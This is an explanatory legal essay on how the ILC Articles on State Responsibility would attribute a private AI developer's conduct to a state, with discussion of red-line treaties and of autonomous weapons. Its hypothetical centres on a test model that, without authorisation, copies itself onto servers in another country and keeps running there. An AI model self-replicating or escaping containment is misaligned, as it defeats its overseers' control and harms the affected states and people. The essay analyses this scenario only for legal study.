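# When a private AI developer's conduct counts as an act of the state under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility

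## What has to be decided when a private company's AI crosses a prohibited line

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken its international obligations and what it then owes to others. Its central text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which lawyers call the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, adopted these 59 short rules in August 2001, along with an official commentary.

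The ILC Articles matter for AI because private companies build most of the strongest models, while international prohibitions mostly bind states. If a company's model does something that international law forbids, it is not obvious that any state has broken the law. A lawyer in a foreign ministry will probably have to decide that first, and an international tribunal may do so years later.

In a hypothetical case, a private developer in one country (the home state) is testing a new model. Without anyone's permission, the model copies itself onto servers in a second country (the injured state) and keeps running there. Both countries are parties to a treaty that forbids AI self-replication without human authorisation. At first, it appears that no official of the home state ordered or knew about the copying. The injured state wants to hold the home state responsible, and the home state replies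 that it did nothing.

### Prohibited lines for AI

A prohibited line, more often called a red line, is an act or capability of an AI system that an international rule forbids outright. Examples from the World Economic Forum (2025) include unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems, and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the best-known campaign for such rules. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it and launched it that September during the UN General Assembly. Its more than 300 prominent signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers distinguish lines on how people use AI, such as bans on giving an AI system nuclear launch authority or using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance,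 from lines on how AI systems behave. Their example on self-replication is a line on behaviour that would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Under that wording, the developer in the invented case crossed the line when it built the model, before any copy reached a foreign server. The organisers endorse no particular line, though, and leave the drafting to scientists and diplomats.

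Very few AI-specific prohibitions bind states today. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons is a political statement. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that commits its parties to keeping AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not ban AI self-replication. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, but only within the EU. Older treaties also apply, even though they don't mention AI. For example, a state that makes a biological weapon breaches the Biological Weapons Convention whether or not a model helped with the design.

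The treaty in the invented case does not exist yet, and governments are still asking for rules. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later the UN Secretary-General urged states to set up safeguards within a year, according to *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026). The rules on responsibility that would apply to such a treaty already exist and are much older than frontier AI.

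### Where the ILC Articles come from and why courts use them

The Commission worked on state responsibility from 1954 to 2001. Its first rapporteur, F. V. García-Amador, concentrated on injuries to foreigners and their property. His successor, Roberto Ago, widened the project to breaches of any international obligation and gave the text its basic structure. Three more rapporteurs followed, and the last of them, James Crawford, oversaw the completion of the final text.

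The ILC Articles are not a treaty. In 2001 the Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and consider later whether to call a conference to turn them into a convention. The Assembly took note of them in Resolution 56/83 that December but left the question of their adoption open. It has returned to the question every three years since 2004 without deciding it. The Commission's own page for the topic, *Texts, instruments and final reports*, lists "None" under treaties concluded on the basis of its drafts.

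The Assembly's legal committee last took up the question in the autumn of 2025. Several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, for legal certainty and equality among states. Others feared that negotiation would upset a careful balance, and some of them thought the ILC Articles already largely reflected customary law, as the United Nations' summary, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, records. The committee adopted its resolution without a vote, and the Assembly followed on 15 December 2025 with Resolution 80/159. According to the International Law Commission's guide to the topic, the Assembly again acknowledged the importance and usefulness of the ILC Articles, invited more comments, and put the question of a convention back on the agenda for its eighty-third session, in 2028.

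Courts already apply the ILC Articles without a treaty, which they can do because much of the text restates customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held in 1999 that the rule attributing the conduct of state organs to the state is customary. In 2008 an investment tribunal called the ILC Articles a codification of custom. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints the commentary together with the case law, counts 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ found that the customary rules on state responsibility apply to climate change too,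 as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Defining state obligations in a warming world*.

Not every article is accepted as customary international law. In 2007, another investment tribunal described the ILC Articles as largely a restatement of the law and partly its progressive development. The US Mission to the United Nations took a similar position in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), saying that some articles document well-accepted rules and that others, which it did not name, go beyond existing custom. A government lawyer who relies on a particular article should therefore be ready to show that it is custom, and the evidence is better for some articles than for others.

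Allinson (2026), in *State Responsibility in Crisis*, argues that the law grew out of disputes between two states, with identifiable actors and discrete wrongful acts, and that private contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported systems do not fit it easily. The invented case resembles those older disputes in having two states and one event, so the only difficulty is in deciding who acted.

### Attribution and breach

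Under Article 2 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law edition, 2001), a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission (a) is attributable to that state under international law and (b) breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or entity as the conduct of a state. It does not determine whether the conduct was lawful. Police officers directing traffic, for example, are performing acts of the state even when they breach no obligation.

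The Articles do not generally require fault or damage, though a particular obligation may. The injured state would not have to prove that the home state intended harm or that the servers were damaged, unless the treaty required it. Omissions count as much as actions. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and warned nobody. Domestic law is no excuse (Article 3), so the home state could not defend itself by showing that its own statutes allowed the developer's test. The home state would be responsible only if the treaty already bound it when the copying happened (Article 13).

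The two parts of Article 2 reflect a distinction Ago insisted on, between primary and secondary rules. A primary rule sets out what a state must or must not do, such as the treaty's ban on self-replication. Secondary rules, which are the subject of the ILC Articles, determine when a breach is the state's and what follows from it. A lawyer therefore needs both texts, because the ILC Articles don't establish whether self-replication is forbidden, and a treaty that forbids it may well not specify whose acts count as the state's.

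The ILC Articles are default rules, and under Article 55 they give way to any special rule that states have agreed among themselves. The negotiators of a red-lines treaty could therefore make each party responsible for the conduct of every AI developer on its territory, which would remove most of the difficulty about attribution. If the treaty has no such rule, the general rules apply.

### Why a company's conduct does not start out as the state's

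Under those general rules, the conduct of private persons is not, as such, the conduct of the state. The Commission notes in its commentary that, in theory, a state might answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, even those with no connection to the government. International law avoids this in order to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and to recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account and not at the instigation of a public authority. The United Nations volume reproduces both reasons.

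AI companies illustrate the second reason. In early 2026 the US Department of War had a $200 million contract with the developer Anthropic that ruled out using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to give up those limits, as the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recount. It would be strange to treat everything such a company does as an act of the government it was refusing. An injured state therefore cannot attribute a developer's conduct to its home state by showing that the developer is registered there.

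Under this rule, a serious cross-border wrong may not count as any state's act. International law has long narrowed this gap by holding states responsible for their own failures to prevent or punish private wrongs, which lawyers call failures of due diligence. In 1923 unknown assassins killed members of an international commission on Greek soil while it was marking out the Greek-Albanian border. The jurists whom the League of Nations consulted on the *Tellini* case answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. Even then, the killing remains a private act. The ICJ's climate opinion has the same structure, in that a state's failure to regulate emissions may be that state's own wrongful act, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related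 obligations*.

The exceptions to the starting rule are in Articles 4 to 11, and a lawyer can check them in order:

- **Article 4:** the conduct of state organs, at any level of government, is the state's.
- **Article 5:** so is the conduct of a body that is not an organ but that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity.
- **Article 6:** an organ that one state lends to another acts for the borrowing state when it exercises that state's governmental authority.
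- **Article 7:** organs and empowered bodies still act for the state when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in their official capacity.
- **Article 8:** private persons act for the state when they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 9:** people who exercise governmental authority because the officials are absent, in circumstances that call for it, act for the state.
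- **Article 10:** the conduct of an insurrection that becomes the new government, or founds a new state, is the conduct of that state.
- **Article 11:** conduct that fits none of the above becomes the state's if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

Conduct that falls outside this list is not the state's unless the state has given some special undertaking. Articles 6, 9 and 10 will almost never apply to an AI company, since they deal with borrowed officials, absent authorities and revolutions. The conduct of an ordinary private lab falls outside the list if no government has empowered, instructed or controlled the lab or adopted its conduct.

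### What depends on the answer

If the injured state establishes both attribution and breach, the home state must stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again (Article 30). It must also make full reparation (Article 31), which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

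How these duties apply to a runaway model depends on how the treaty describes the wrong. If the wrong is the act of copying, it was complete when the copy arrived, even though its effects continue, and removing the copy is a matter of reparation. If the wrong is letting an unauthorised copy run, it continues for as long as the copy runs, and the home state has to end it. The injured state can switch off servers on its own soil if it can find them, but it may still need the home state to make the developer disclose what it knows about where the model went.

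A finding of responsibility can also allow the injured state to take countermeasures. These are steps that would normally breach an obligation owed to the responsible state, but the law excuses them because they are meant to make that state comply. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. For example, the injured state might suspend some of its obligations under a trade agreement with the home state until the home state meets its own.

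If the copying was a purely private act, and the home state neglected no duty of its own, then the home state has committed no wrongful act. An injured state that mistakenly attributes the copying to the home state and suspends the trade agreement in response is itself in breach. It could not claim compensation from the home state, but it could still prosecute the developer or sue it under domestic law, because the ILC Articles deal only with the responsibility of states and leave the company's own liability to other rules.

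## Reading the prohibition to see whom it binds

The treaty in the invented case forbids AI self-replication without human authorisation, but that description leaves out who must not do it. The drafters could have written the ban in at least three ways:

- No state shall develop or use an AI system that copies itself without human authorisation.
- Each state shall ensure that no one under its jurisdiction develops or uses such a system.
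- No AI system shall copy itself without human authorisation.

These can be called the "no state" clause, the "ensure" clause and the "no system" clause, and the injured state would have to prove something different under each.

### What the injured state has to prove

Under the "no state" clause, the injured state must show that the home state itself developed or used the model. A private company developed it, so the claim fails unless one of the rules in Articles 4 to 11 attributes the company's conduct to the state. Without attribution, the home state can admit everything the model did and still win. The verb "use" is also a problem, because copying that nobody wanted is not obviously a "use" of the model, even if a government laboratory built it. "Develop" fits better, provided the treaty covers any model that can copy itself.

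Under the "ensure" clause, the injured state's complaint is about the home state's own failure, perhaps a missing statute or a regulator that ignored a warning. Article 2 still requires attribution, but this is easy to establish because parliaments and regulators are state organs. For this reason, Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, places duties about the conduct of third parties under the breach element of Article 2. The developer's conduct remains private, as the killings did in the *Tellini* case.

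Courts have not always read a duty to "ensure" something as a guarantee. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a state's duty to ensure that the mining contractors it sponsors follow the rules. The chamber held that the state must make its best possible efforts, and that a contractor's violation does not by itself put the state in breach. A tribunal would probably read "ensure" the same way in an AI treaty unless the text indicated otherwise, so the injured state would have to show that the home state's efforts fell short.

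An "ensure" clause probably also bars the state from building the forbidden system itself. The Genocide Convention expressly obliges states to prevent genocide but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. The ICJ held in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007) that the duty to prevent genocide necessarily implies a duty not to commit it. The reverse inference is much harder to defend, since a state that promises not to build a system has not promised to stop everyone else from building it.

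The "no system" clause describes the prohibited event best but is the least clear about what states must do. Treaties bind the states that join them, and an AI system cannot join. Even *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI agents that would refuse to breach a chosen treaty, does not treat those agents as having legal duties. The clause must therefore place some duty on states, and the parties to a dispute would disagree about which duty. The home state would argue that it only promised not to run such systems itself, which would again raise the question of whether the company's conduct is attributable to the state. The injured state would reply that a ban on what AI systems do is pointless unless states have to control the companies that build them. It might even argue that each state party guaranteed the result, and is in breach whenever a system under its jurisdiction copies itself.

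Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, a tribunal would read the wording in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Neighbouring articles might settle whom the prohibition binds, for example if they required every party to license developers. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for impersonal wording, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to support their own draft treaty. The protocol begins "It is prohibited to employ" such lasers, and names the parties only in the next sentence, which forbids them to transfer the weapons to anyone. That vagueness matters little in a treaty about weapons that armies use, but it would matter more in a treaty about AI, where the most likely violator is a company.

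Drafters who want to bind individuals directly can use international criminal law. Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether crimes against humanity could cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Convicting the researcher would not make their home state responsible.

### How existing treaties deal with private actors

The weapons conventions use both the "no state" clause and something like the "ensure" clause. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids each party to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the same activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere.

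A case from Japan shows why both articles are needed. In 1993, eleven years after Japan joined the convention, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo grew anthrax bacteria and sprayed them from a building in Tokyo. This would not count as Japan developing a biological weapon, so Article I does not cover it. The legal question would be whether Japan had met its duty under Article IV to take the measures needed to stop such groups.

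Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do, including by passing criminal laws. It must not permit such activities in any place under its control. It must also extend those criminal laws to its nationals abroad, a duty that covers individuals but not companies. If an AI treaty copied Article VII, an engineer working in a developer's foreign office would still be subject to the criminal law of their own country.

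Copying Article VII would also let the injured state check for a breach simply by looking at whether the home state had a law against unauthorised self-replication. If it had none, it was in breach before the developer's test began. Compensation would be harder to obtain, because reparation covers only the injury that the wrongful act caused. The home state could argue that the missing statute did not cause the injury, since the developer never meant the model to escape and a criminal penalty would not have prevented the escape.

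The Council of Europe's AI convention asks less of states where private companies are concerned. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, and finds that it creates no obligation aimed specifically at general-purpose models. Article 3 divides AI activities according to who carries them out:

- Each party must apply the convention to the activities of public authorities, and of private actors acting on their behalf.
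- Each party must "address" the risks from other private actors in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's own principles and obligations or by taking other appropriate measures.

SecurityWeek noted that the treaty uses "apply" for public authorities but "address" for private industry, and concluded that industry has much more freedom. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that each state decides how far companies must comply. Both readings are largely right, although a state that did nothing about private AI would still breach the treaty.

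A developer testing a model on its own account would fall in the second group. It might even fall outside the convention, because Article 3 excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. National defence is also outside the scope, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The injured state in the invented case would get very little from the convention.

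The phrase "acting on their behalf" resembles the attribution rules in Articles 5 and 8, but its purpose is to define the activities to which a party must apply the convention. The general attribution rules still determine whether a contractor's conduct counts as the state's own.

The convention's reach is growing slowly. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May 2026 and counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

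### Article 55 and special rules of attribution

Drafters can also change the attribution rule itself, because under Article 55 the ILC Articles give way to special rules on the conditions for a wrongful act, and attribution is one of those conditions. Lawyers call such a special rule *lex specialis*. According to the Commission's commentary, which Milanovic quotes, the two provisions must actually conflict, or there must be a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. It is not enough that they deal with the same subject.

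In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Bosnia argued before the ICJ that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the Court should assess Serbia's control over the operation as a whole rather than over each act. The Court rejected this argument, holding that attribution rules do not vary with the nature of the wrong "in the absence of a clearly expressed lex specialis". Since even genocide did not justify a looser test, an injured state is unlikely to succeed by arguing that runaway, self-replicating AI is too dangerous for the ordinary rules.

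Milanovic knows of no treaty text that clearly expresses a special attribution rule, although he thinks such rules can also emerge from the practice of states and international bodies. The Commission struggled to find examples but pointed to the Convention against Torture, which covers only torture that an official inflicts, instigates or acquiesces in. Milanovic objects that this requirement is part of the definition of torture and does not affect whose conduct counts as the state's. He says the treaty might have affected attribution if it had said that states "shall be responsible for torture which their public officials acquiesced in".

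The same distinction would matter in an AI treaty. A ban on "self-replication in which a public official acquiesces" narrows what the treaty forbids. The treaty would change attribution if it said, "The conduct of a developer whose dangerous tests a public official knowingly tolerated is the conduct of that state." A rule covering every developer on a party's territory could use the same wording. Combined with a "no state" clause, that rule would put the home state in breach as soon as its private developer did what the clause prohibits.

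The best-known treaty rule of roughly this kind is Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. Many space lawyers read this as a special rule that makes a private company's space activities the state's own. But the article also makes states responsible for assuring that those activities comply with the treaty, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise private operators. That part looks more like a duty to prevent. An AI treaty that copied the whole article would have the same ambiguity, so it would be safer to write that the company's *conduct* is the state's than that the state is *responsible* for the company.

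A special rule can also narrow attribution, sometimes by accident. In *Al Tamimi v. Oman* (2015), an investment tribunal interpreted a trade agreement that covered state enterprises and other persons when they exercised delegated governmental authority. The tribunal took this to exclude attribution based on state control, which Article 8 would otherwise have allowed. Milanovic thinks the reasoning was mistaken, because naming one route to attribution does not logically exclude the others. Earlier, in *UPS v. Canada*, which concerned the conduct of the state-owned Canada Post, the tribunal found that NAFTA's own chapter on monopolies and state enterprises displaced the general rule on state organs. A red-lines treaty that mentioned only developers "acting on behalf of" a government could likewise be read to exclude other grounds for attribution. A sentence preserving the general rules of attribution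 would prevent that reading.

*Treaty-Following AI* encourages states to settle attribution either in general or within particular AI treaties. It favors interpreting the existing ILC Articles so that the acts of treaty-following agents count as acts of the states that deploy them. But the proposal leaves out agents that private actors deploy, so it would not help with the developer in the invented case.

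### What draft AI treaties say about private developers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development. Their November 2025 draft treats private developers much as the weapons conventions treat private weapon-makers. Under Article I, a party does not develop superintelligence and "prohibits and prevents" its development within the party's borders and jurisdiction.

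Article IV sets numerical limits on the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A party must not train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Article VIII follows the same pattern for prohibited research, and Article IX requires each party to give a domestic agency the power to penalise researchers who break the rules. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and individuals.

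These duties leave the developer's conduct private, so whether the state is in breach depends largely on the word "permit". If a company hides a training run from its government, it is hard to say that the government permitted it. The draft supports that reading because it requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, which would be odd if the party were automatically in breach already. A government that chose not to look would have a weaker defence, since Article I also requires it to "prevent" such runs.

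Attribution matters much less in the enforcement part of the draft. Article XII allows parties to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, when there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor", which could be a private lab, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. A state could then face an attack on data centres in its territory even if the lab's conduct was not attributable to the state and the state had breached no duty to prevent it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence to justify such actions, but the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and whether states may use force in self-defence against something that has not yet happened is among the most disputed questions in international law.

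The basic structure has changed little between versions. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) again describes a ban on developing superintelligence and a ban on letting others within the jurisdiction work towards it.

A treaty lawyer would notice that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence in *Article I* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but "does not develop" it in the November 2025 draft. "Shall" is the usual word for a binding duty, and a foreign ministry would probably put it back. The drafters admit in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, that they are "not well-versed in international law".

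So far, governments have mostly discussed institutions. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions usually set general duties and leave the details to later protocols, so rules on private developers might come only in those protocols.

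### Choosing between attribution and prevention

A special attribution rule is the surest way to hold a state responsible when a private developer crosses the line. The injured state would only have to prove that a developer on the home state's territory did so. It would not need to know what the home state's regulators had done, or whether any official had heard of the test. The rule would also give every government a strong reason to supervise the labs on its territory closely.

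Under this approach, the home state would owe full reparation if the model escaped, even if the state had licensed the developer, inspected it and ordered it to stop. This heavy burden would fall mainly on the countries with the most AI companies, which are also the countries a treaty most needs. Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential to any agreement. Milanovic objects more generally that attribution rules hold international law together and that changing them from one subject to the next is hard to justify.

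States accepted something close to this in space law, but launches are few, conspicuous and easy to license. The largest training runs share some of those features because they need thousands of specialised chips. A small team's work modifying a downloaded model on rented computers has almost none of them, and few governments would want to answer for everything such a team does.

A duty to prevent requires governments to do only what they can. It also fits with *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), which argues that industry self-restraint will not preserve red lines and that most rules on AI will depend on states for enforcement. A breach is hard to prove, however, because the injured state has to show what the home state should have done, and the evidence is in the files of a foreign regulator and a foreign company. If the developer told its regulator nothing, the home state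 can plead ignorance, and the dispute is then about whether it should have known.

Drafters can reduce this problem by breaking prevention into specific duties. Under the MIRI draft, a party must report every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it starts, including runs by private companies, and must hand over the training code. It must also admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the treaty's governing council. A missing report or a refused inspection is much easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care. The most promising approach for a red-lines treaty is probably to add specific duties like these to the combination used in the weapons conventions, a ban on the state's own conduct plus a duty to prevent. This would still leave a gap where a government fulfilled every listed duty and the model escaped anyway.

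Compensation for that remaining case does not require attribution. In its general commentary in the United Nations volume, the Commission notes that states sometimes have to pay for the harmful consequences of conduct that international law does not prohibit. The duty to pay is then a primary rule, and the state commits a wrongful act only if it fails to pay. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, for example, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface, whether or not anyone was at fault. An AI treaty could likewise require the home state to pay for damage from models developed on its territory, and leave it to recover the money from the developer. The injured state would get compensation without having to prove that the home state had broken the ban, but it could not take countermeasures unless the home state refused to pay or had breached some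 other duty.

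## Identifying whose conduct a model's act is

The injured state complains about something a model did, but the attribution rules do not mention models. They attribute the conduct of organs, persons, groups of persons and entities to a state. Boutin (2023), in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, reads all these words to mean human beings, alone or in groups. On that reading, a state cannot be responsible for a harmful event with no human action or omission behind it. Governments have taken a similar position on military AI. A document from a 2024 summit on the subject says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", as Rohit Gupta notes in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024).

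The injured state therefore has to prove two links:

- The link to the company connects the model's act to something that people at the developer did or failed to do.
- The link to the state connects those people to the home state, through one of the rules in Articles 4 to 11.

In most disputes, it is clear which person acted. If a soldier shoots across a border, lawyers start by asking which state the soldier served. When an AI model acts, it is open to argument which human conduct is at issue. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for an AI that acts on its own an untested legal question.

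### Choosing the human conduct to complain about

Because a wrongful act can combine several actions and omissions, as the Commission's commentary on Article 1 notes in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the injured state can choose what to complain about, and its choice affects the rest of the case. Suppose that the treaty began to bind the home state on 1 May, and that events at the developer went as follows:

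| Conduct | Date | Who acted | Difficulty for the injured state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model that can copy itself | Finished on 10 March | The training team | The treaty did not yet bind the home state |
| Removing the model's safeguards for a test | 2 June | A safety researcher | Removing a safeguard may not count as "developing" or "using" a system |
| Deploying the model in a test with internet access | 3 June | The manager who approved the test | The manager meant to use the model only on the company's own machines |
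| Failing to contain the model | Night of 3 June | The security team | An omission is wrongful only if there was a duty to act |
| Failing to stop the model after an alarm | 5 to 9 June | Executives who waited four days | The first copy already existed |

If the injured state complains only about the training, it probably loses, because the company finished that work seven weeks before the treaty applied. It could argue that development continued into June, since the researcher was still changing the model. Complaining about the test avoids the problem with dates, but the home state will argue that an escape is not a "use". The four days of delay matter most if the treaty forbids letting an unauthorised copy run.

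The choice of act also determines whose connection to the state the lawyer has to examine. If an official from a government testing body had removed the safeguards, the removal would be an act of the home state, while the training and the delay would remain private. A lawyer should therefore list the separate acts before turning to Articles 4 to 11, and can plead more than one act.

Some of these acts come well before any harm. Boutin makes the same point about armies, which can incur responsibility by developing or buying an AI system if doing so breaches an existing obligation, such as the duty to review new weapons. Establishing responsibility then doesn't require explaining what the system later did on the battlefield.

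### Whether people still act when the machine decides

Lawyers have mostly discussed the link between machines and people in connection with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Boutin argues that attribution needs a causal link between human conduct and the breach, and looks for that link in different places depending on how much control people really have:

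- A soldier uses image recognition as an aid while also looking at the target. The soldier's own conduct is the basis for attribution.
- An air defence system fires by itself once someone has switched it on. The operator has very little time to intervene, so the conduct that counts is the decision by military or political leaders to deploy the system and set its limits.
- A system recommends targets and an operator approves them. If the operator cannot really assess the recommendations, the decision to adopt the system may count instead.
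- A future system acts independently, beyond human control. The link to any human conduct might then be too weak.

Boutin suggests that a tribunal could apply Article 8 to such a future system by treating the AI itself as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its control. She is uneasy about this because it implies that machines have their own legal or moral standing, and she would rather keep human beings at the centre of the law.

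The developer's test in the hypothetical case most resembles the air defence system. A manager approved the test and decided what the model could access, though nobody approved the copying. Under Boutin's approach, the manager's decisions connect the model's act to the company.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, finds this reasoning inconsistent. If deciding to switch on an air defence system is enough, it is hard to see why deciding to deploy a more independent weapon is not. Gaeta's main objection is that the ILC Articles do not require a causal link for attribution. Ago, who designed the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The law treats certain people's conduct as the state's because they carry out the state's functions.

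Gaeta therefore concludes that when soldiers launch an attack with an autonomous weapon, the attack is the state's act even if the weapon hits something nobody meant to hit. The armed forces call such strikes "unintended engagements". The weapon, however unpredictable, remains a tool of the people who use it. Gaeta also worries that a state could otherwise escape responsibility for an unlawful attack by blaming software that no one can explain.

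Gaeta's account fits the ILC Articles better, since under the Commission's commentary, factual causation alone is also not enough for attribution. But causation can still matter if the obligation that the state allegedly breached requires it. For example, if a treaty forbade states to cause an AI system to replicate, the injured state would have to show that the test caused the copying, whereas if the treaty forbade them to develop a system that can replicate, it would need to prove only the development.

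Gupta also rejects causation as a basis for attribution, and reads Boutin as absolving the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. This overstates their disagreement, because Boutin proposes Article 8 so that the state remains responsible, and concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility. The weakness of her solution is that the rule on excess of authority in Article 7, as Gaeta notes, does not extend to those who act for the state only under Article 8, so it would not cover an AI agent that went beyond its instructions.

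### Treating the machine as the state's agent

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, tests the law on a hypothetical case. An automatic defence system guards a military base near a front line and looks for armed people who approach and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack come towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The system misidentifies them as attackers and fires without human approval.

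Pacholska argues that, under existing law, the wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a weapon. The commander is a state organ, so the act is the state's, without proof that the commander was at fault. Treating the decision as the wrongful act can expose the commander to disciplinary or criminal charges, even if the weapon had passed its legal review and failed in conditions just like those of its tests.

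Pacholska therefore proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state that fields them, much like state organs. The weapon's conduct would then be attributed to the state directly rather than through the commander. The legal basis would be a broad reading of Article 4 to cover "organs or agents", drawing on an advisory opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska presents this as a suggestion for what the law should become, and does not want to make weapons subjects of international law. Gupta objects that the proposal's supporters have yet to find a basis for it in the law of responsibility, which was written with people in mind.

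Pacholska defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a framework that people have set, and wrote in 2022 that none existed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that drones that identified their own targets have since killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine. The drones' maker said that the people launching them selected an area and knew that everything in it would die. The drones were autonomous in the ordinary sense, because they identified their own targets, but probably not in Pacholska's. Because a person chose the area and launched the swarm, a lawyer can attribute the attack through that person without a new rule.

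Jaemin Lee, a South Korean scholar of international law, has a more basic doubt, which Gupta quotes and answers. Lee thinks AI systems may eventually exceed human control, perhaps by enough to call for legal personhood. Holding a creator or owner responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled would then be problematic. On this view, state responsibility for AI depends on first settling what kind of thing an AI system is.

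Gupta replies that people still deploy and use these systems, and that a state can be responsible through what those people do. Even when a state is not responsible in this way, it may still have breached its own duty to prevent harm to others. Gupta accepts that AI systems may one day move so freely through computer networks that nobody can sensibly connect them to a state, but does not think this has happened yet.

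Lee's doubt seems reasonable for a copy that has spent a year on foreign servers, modified itself and made further copies. It is much weaker for the first copy in the invented case, which the model made hours after a manager gave it internet access. A tribunal could find people at the company responsible for that first copy without settling the nature of AI.

### From armed forces to a private lab

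All of these writers are mainly concerned with armed forces, and soldiers are state organs. Linking a weapon to the soldiers who used it therefore also links it to the state. In the invented case, the same reasoning links the model's act only to the developer.

Treating a model as a tool is still useful, because the developer then cannot disown the copying by pointing out that no employee requested it. Boutin's search for earlier decisions also works inside a company, where the manager who approved a test may have influenced the outcome more than the engineer monitoring it.

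The conclusion that the state is responsible does not extend to the invented case. Gaeta reaches it only if people whose conduct is already attributable to the state deploy the system, and testing its own product does not by itself mean that a company is carrying out a state function. Pacholska's proposal has the same limit. The ICJ's definition of an agent covers someone whom an organ of the United Nations has charged with carrying out one of its functions, and no organ of the home state charged this model with anything. If the model were anyone's agent, it would be the developer's. Boutin relies on Article 8, which requires instructions, direction or control from the state, and there were none from the home state.

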